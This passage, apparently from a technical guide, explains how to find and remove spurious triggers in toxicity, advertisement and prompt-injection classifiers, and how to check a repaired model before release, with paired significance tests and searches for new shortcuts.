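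### Why fewer false positives can mean more false negatives

With another training method, UNMASK's patterns did worse than the PMI words. The method, product of experts, first trains a small model that sees only the suspected patterns. It then trains the main model while adding the two models' log-probabilities together:

log p(y | x) = log p_main(y | x) + log p_pattern(y | x) + constant

After training, the team discards the small model and uses only the main one. The small model is meant to account for whatever the patterns can predict, so that the main model has to learn everything else.

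Worst-group accuracy with this method was 65.96% for UNMASK's patterns and 69.34% for the PMI words. Compared with the average of the three simpler sources in the table, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 groups, all the sources were within 0.6 points of each other, so retraining on UNMASK's patterns had mostly exchanged false positives for missed toxic comments.

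The method itself probably explains this. When a toxic comment names a religion, the small model already predicts "toxic" from the religious word, so the combined prediction is nearly right and the main model learns little from the comment. When a friendly comment names the same religion, the small model is wrong, and the main model has to learn to predict "non-toxic" strongly enough to correct it. The main model therefore learns much more about clearing comments about religion than about catching abuse in them.

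Other repairs can have the same effect, because a trigger often helps a model catch harmful texts. Suppose a model flags comments whose log-odds of "toxic" are above 0, and naming a religion adds 1 to those log-odds.

| Comment naming a religion | Other evidence | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated but harmless | −0.6 | 0.4, flagged | −0.6, passed |
| Veiled abuse | −0.3 | 0.7, flagged | −0.3, missed |

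The model had flagged the veiled abuse for a bad reason, and without that reason it has too little evidence to flag the comment. Lowering the threshold to −0.45 would classify both comments correctly. But the lower threshold would apply to every comment on the site, including those that never mention religion, and would produce new false positives among them.

A better solution is to add, for each harmless text with the trigger, a harmful text that is equally hard to recognise. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) does this for advertisements that may mislead people about the linked page. A language model invents page summaries that look misleading but are not, and others that are misleading but look honest. It is instructed to produce only summaries that are plausible for the advertisement.

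### Rewriting the violating span

*Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), published by Microsoft, describes a way to make counterexamples from texts that break the rules. Several language models mark the words that cause the violation, and the method keeps the spans on which they agree. A language model then rewrites only those spans so that the text complies with the policy. Finally, a model labels the new text, and the method keeps it only if the label has changed.

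For example, an advertisement might read "Family-run shop in Leeds. Our herbal tea cures diabetes. Free delivery." The rewritten version could be "Family-run shop in Leeds. Our herbal tea tastes of ginger. Free delivery." If "free delivery" had been common in rule-breaking advertisements, the training data now includes it in a compliant one too. Unlike the counterfactual edits used to confirm triggers, this edit is meant to change the correct label while leaving everything else in place.

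This weakens triggers outside the violating span but not inside it. The word "diabetes" disappears from the compliant version, so the new examples make it an even better predictor of a violation. The model may then flag an advertisement for a diabetes charity. Counterexamples like InjecGuard's, which keep the suspected word and change its surroundings, would cover this case. If the model that performs the final check has the same triggers as the one under repair, it would reject correct rewrites that still contain a trigger, which are the most useful ones.

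*Disarming Strategic Text* reports improvements of up to 6.3 points in the area under the precision-recall curve, on data from real advertisement moderation and on toxic comments. The best ratio of rewritten to original texts depended on the task, and adding more rewritten texts beyond it reduced the benefit. InjecGuard had a similar peak at around 1,000 texts. There is no standard ratio, so a team should try several and compare them on data separate from the final test set.

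### Earlier attempts to debias toxicity detectors

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested general debiasing methods on detectors that reacted to swear words, identity terms and African American English. The methods did little to prevent the biased behaviour. Automatically correcting the labels of tweets in African American English worked better, and the researchers concluded that fixing biased labels is more effective than debiasing a model trained on them.

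In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) studied hate speech detection on four platforms. They separated words that are genuine evidence of hate from those merely correlated with it, and found that different kinds of spurious word need different treatment. A team therefore shouldn't apply the same repair to identity terms and punctuation marks.

Li and Liu tried debiasing their guardrail with a method from the 2021 paper that pooled attention scores to find spurious words. This raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 86.7%, almost as high as their own repair did, but lowered the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 65.5%. Their own repair raised that share slightly.

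Language models can now write and check thousands of counterexamples for a few dollars, where researchers once had to filter or reweight the data they had. Tools like UNMASK can also confirm that a model uses a pattern before anyone tries to remove it, which avoids pointless work. When Ravuru and Srivastava refitted a film review model using patterns that it did not rely on, its accuracy only fell from 92.1% to 91.9%. LEACE, a method that erases the patterns from the model's internal numbers, cut its accuracy to 72.2%, because words like "terrible" are legitimate evidence in a review.

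If annotators marked harmless posts in a dialect as toxic, balancing the groups will still teach the model those mistakes. A language model that checks new examples may make the same mistakes.

### Checks before release

Before a repaired model replaces the old one, the team should measure both kinds of error on the same messages. Comparing verdicts message by message is far more sensitive than comparing two error rates. Suppose that the old model misses 200 of 2,000 harmful messages and the new one misses 216. As separate rates, 10.0% and 10.8% are easily within chance. But if the new model misses 30 messages that the old one caught, and catches 14 that the old one missed, the test statistic is

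z = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 2.4

which is fairly strong evidence that the repair has made the model miss more. The messages on which the two models agree don't enter the formula.

The team should also test slices that the repair was not meant to change. InjecGuard's extra attack formats improved results on attacks and ordinary prompts, and only a separate set of prompts with trigger words revealed the damage. If this check covers many slices, it needs a correction for the number of tests, as the search for triggers did.

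The next step is to search the retrained model for triggers again, since retraining can replace one shortcut with another. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 to detect attacks hidden in documents from several sources. As it got better at catching attacks in Wikipedia text, its false-positive rate on Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%. The guardrail had apparently begun to treat Wikipedia text itself as a sign of an attack. PIGuard developed the same problem, but a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal representations did not, which is some evidence for refitting only the last layer.

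To find the new trigger, the team would have to compare error rates by source or run slice discovery again. A test for the old trigger would not have found it, and repeating the vocabulary scan wouldn't help because the new trigger is a style, not a word. The overall false-positive rate might not have revealed it either, if Wikipedia text were a small part of the test data.

The team should repeat the retraining with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the data and other chance elements of training. When Ravuru and Srivastava refitted the last layer of a BERT sentence-pair model with the original study's settings, its accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, compared with about 85% before the repair. A different penalty on the weights made the results stable. RoBERTa's accuracy stayed within half a point across seeds, so a method that is stable on one model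 may not be stable on another. The best threshold can also vary widely. For the DeBERTa detector that Shire and Kim trained, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 on validation data across five seeds, so a team that retrains a model and keeps the old threshold could get very different error rates.
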